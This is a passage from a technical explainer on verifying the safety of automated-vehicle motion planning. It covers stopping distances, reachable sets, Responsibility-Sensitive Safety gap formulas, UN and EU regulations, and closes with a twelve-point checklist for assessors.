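0.4 × v + v² / (2 × 3.9) = 40

which gives 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. An obstacle that hides part of the road lowers the limit without any separate rule for blind corners, as long as the software treats hidden road as possibly occupied.

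When a fully automated vehicle makes such a stop because of a fault or because it has reached the edge of its permitted conditions, European Union rules say it should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. Stopping from 20 m/s at 4.0 m/s² takes 50 m. The wet road in the example does not quite allow that deceleration, so a fallback designed around it needs a gentler version for rain. If a failure affects the brakes or steering, the stop must also account for their remaining performance. A fault that leaves only 2 m/s² of braking doubles the stopping distance to 100 m, so the software has to recompute the command limits when the fault occurs.

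Vehicles with standing passengers have tighter limits. Unless specific traffic rules apply, the same text limits their combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³, although emergency manoeuvres may exceed both. A shuttle bus within these limits needs about 23 m to stop from 10 m/s, about 2 m more than if it could brake at 2.4 m/s² immediately. At 10 m/s, the tightest curve it can follow has a radius of 42 m, and it can't brake while following that curve.

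A stop may also leave the car somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing or the fast lane of a motorway. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 comment by SAE, an engineering standards body, on the draft UN rules for automated driving. According to SAE, the draft required no report when a car completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other traffic on the way. A manufacturer should record both kinds of event anyway, because they show whether the fallback works.

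### Computing everywhere a vehicle could go

A reachable set contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a given time, whatever its driver does within stated limits. If the ego vehicle's planned path never overlaps another vehicle's reachable set, no behaviour within those limits can cause a collision.

Such a set can be computed only because the commands are limited. If acceleration were unlimited, the vehicle could reach any position almost instantly. The software starts from the range of possible current states, applies the motion model with every allowed command, and encloses the result in a simple shape. It then repeats this from that shape. The shape must include every state the vehicle could reach, so the software makes it slightly too large at each step, and the excess accumulates.

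In simple cases, the extreme commands alone determine the reachable range. The table shows this range for a car that starts at 15 m/s and may brake at up to 8 m/s², accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and corner at up to 4 m/s².

| Time | Shortest distance travelled | Longest distance travelled | Largest movement to either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 11.0 m | 16.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 14.1 m | 36.0 m | 10 m |
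| 3 s | 14.1 m | 58.5 m | 22.5 m |

The sideways figures use 5 m/s² instead of 4 because a car that has already turned can combine its forward acceleration of 3 m/s² with its cornering acceleration of 4 m/s², giving √(3² + 4²) = 5 m/s². Using 4 would make the set too small for the result to be a guarantee.

After two seconds, this car could be three lanes away. Software can shrink the set of reachable positions by assuming that drivers stay on the road, keep to their direction of travel or obey the speed limit. Each assumption makes the set more useful, but the guarantee can fail if a driver breaks the assumption.

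The same calculation works for the ego vehicle, so engineers need not rely only on measured tracking errors. They can include the controller in the model and compute every path the car could take if the starting state, delay and disturbances stay within stated bounds. A constant disturbance of 0.5 m/s² would push an uncontrolled car 1 m off its plan in two seconds. A controller corrects most of that error, so the computed paths stay close to the plan. The computation covers combinations of conditions that track tests missed, but its accuracy depends on the bounds and the vehicle model.

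### Feasible forecasts of other vehicles

A forecast of another vehicle's motion cannot support the claim made for the ego vehicle, because the other vehicle has no controller tracking the forecast. Its driver may do something else that is equally feasible.

Feasibility removes some false alarms. For instance, a rollout with curvature commands cannot forecast that a parked car will slide sideways into the lane. Baden and colleagues argue that making forecasts more trustworthy now matters more than improving their already high accuracy. But an assessor should give a forecast no credit for looking realistic, because a forecast that obeys physics is easier to believe but can still be wrong.

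The greater danger is a limit that excludes motion real vehicles can make. Suppose the forecaster limits other cars to 4 m/s² of lateral acceleration and a driver at 15 m/s swerves at 7 m/s². After 1.5 s, the car has moved almost 8 m sideways, but the furthest forecast is 4.5 m, short by about the width of a lane. Skidding cars, vehicles pushed by a collision and vehicles under tow, like the pickup in Waymo's recall, can leave the forecast range at any speed.

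Limits should therefore be cautious for the ego vehicle and generous for other vehicles. If a team uses the same limits for both, they will be wrong for at least one. The safety case should state what share of recorded vehicles exceeded the forecaster's limits, after removing measurement noise, and describe what the ego vehicle would have done in those cases.

### Likely forecasts, worst cases and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

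A planner can guard against what other drivers will probably do, everything they could do, or everything they could reasonably do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye published in 2017, takes the last approach. It assumes limits on how other road users behave, uses them to define safe distances, and requires the car to respond as soon as a distance becomes unsafe.

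For a car following another in the same lane, the required gap is:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the deceleration it is guaranteed to achieve when braking. For the car in front, w is its speed and c is its maximum deceleration when braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

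With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the gap is 40 m. If the engineer assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 32 m. If that car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 8 m/s, unless it brakes harder than the assumed 4 m/s².

A wet road changes both braking figures. With b = 3.5 and c = 3.9 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of only 22 m, because the car in front cannot stop quickly either. But that car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch. If it can still brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 48 m. The cautious choice is to assume low friction for the ego vehicle and high friction for the car in front.

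Overtaking shows how far the three approaches can differ. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a car in the next lane with 1.5 m between them and needs about 1.8 s to get past.

- The most likely forecast has the other car staying in its lane, so the planner goes ahead.
- The reachable set, with 4 m/s² of lateral acceleration, extends across the 1.5 m gap within 0.9 s. The planner can't prove that overtaking is safe and stays behind.
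- RSS assumes that neither driver will suddenly swerve. If each car may drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s² for half a second and then corrects at 1 m/s² or more, the two need 0.2 m between them. With a buffer of 0.3 m, the required gap is 0.5 m, and the planner goes ahead.

Forecasts of likely motion let a car drive normally, merge into traffic and anticipate turns. But rare behaviour causes the crashes, and a network's training data contains little of it, so good average accuracy does not show that the car is safe. Guan and colleagues list safety assurance while the car is driving among the field's open problems.

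Reachable sets give the strongest guarantee and need no probabilities. They suit short horizons, where the sets are still small, and the verified stop, which only has to work until the car is stationary. Over longer horizons they block ordinary driving. A car that waits until no other vehicle could reach its path will never join a busy road, and waiting creates its own risks.

RSS takes little computation, and anyone can read its assumptions. It also helps after a crash, because investigators can see which driver broke which bound. However, a driver who exceeds the bounds can still hit a car that keeps every RSS distance and injure its passengers. The guarantee also depends on correct measurements of distance and speed, and someone has to choose values for the bounds.

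Regulators have made similar choices. UNECE's Regulation No. 157 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle that brakes with its full performance, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. For a slower vehicle that cuts in at constant speed and has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 s, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

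At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. This corresponds to a response time of 0.35 s followed by braking at 6 m/s². On the wet road from the earlier example, a car that responded just as quickly would still hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 6 m/s. The regulation separately requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather, so an assessor should ask how the manufacturer meets the cut-in requirement in rain.

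### What the standards and regulations require

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which include EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others may turn into national law. Both cover systems that do all the driving within defined conditions, even if a person must take over on request.

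According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts of both forms relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A feasibility proof can be part of that evidence, but its assumptions about friction, load and tracking need their own evidence. The human benchmark is also relevant to the wet-road example, since a careful driver would slow down in rain.

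Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft, regulators could check the manufacturer's figures by demanding demonstrations, audits or further tests, and would judge whether the simulations were credible. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits. For a command rollout, those limits include tyre slip and the lateral acceleration above which the motion model stops matching the car.

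Drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggest how such an assessment might work. An assessor may choose test scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and may test inside the system's permitted conditions, at their edge or beyond them. For example, if the manufacturer claims that the car can stop within 25 m, the assessor might test this on the most slippery road the manufacturer allows. If the system is involved in a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause. These papers explain the rules and do not add obligations. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two more rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

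In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The country's road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), including on possible conflicts with existing US standards. Consumer Reports (2026) replied that the comparison with a human driver means little without objective criteria, and that a safety case without independent assessment could become a paperwork exercise. Both objections also apply to the claim that a plan is feasible, which means little until someone other than the manufacturer has checked the limits and the assumptions behind them.

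Industry standards cover parts of the same argument. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when no component has failed but a function is inadequate for some condition. The wet-road stop is an example, with rain as the triggering condition. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold once the vehicle is in service. The distance between planned and driven positions would be a good indicator.

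ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. Hard limits on the output reduce what the manufacturer has to prove about the network, because no output can exceed them. The limits don't show that the network chooses the right manoeuvre, so that still needs evidence from data and testing. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes an ISO guidance document that covers everything from design to monitoring after release. The guidance applies to cars, lorries and buses but exempts systems already in development when it was published.

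### An assessor's checklist

1. Obtain the motion model, the numerical limits and the point in the software where they apply. Find out whether anything changes the plan afterwards, such as smoothing or a collision-avoidance module.
2. Take the lowest friction in the permitted operating conditions, and recalculate the stopping distance from top speed with full load, downhill. Compare it with the distance the sensors can see.
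3. Compare planned and driven positions, separately for hard braking, tight turns and low speed. Ask for the worst case and the number of independent manoeuvres, and check that the collision margin is larger than the worst case.
4. For each assumption, find the monitor, its detection time and the distance the car covers before it reacts. If the reaction comes too late, the assumption has to hold in advance, through a lower speed or a longer gap.
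5. Introduce faults on a test track or in simulation: a wet surface, half the braking force, extra load and 0.3 s of extra delay. Check that the software recomputes its limits.
6. Confirm that the car has a verified stop at every moment, including just after a rejected plan. Block the stopping place and watch what happens.
7. Check that the collision test uses the car's full outline and covers the time between planned positions.
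8. Compare the limits for other vehicles with those for the ego vehicle. Replay recordings of skids, towed vehicles and violent swerves, and see whether the forecasts include the real motion.
9. Ask where each worst-case bound on other drivers comes from and how often real drivers exceed it.
10. Check that simulated collision rates come from vehicles with the same limits as the real car, on wet as well as dry roads.
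11. Make sure the car records invalid starting states, relaxed limits, large tracking errors and fallback stops, including stops in unsafe places and conflicts on the way to them.
12. Repeat the affected checks after every change to the network, the controller, the tyres or the brakes.
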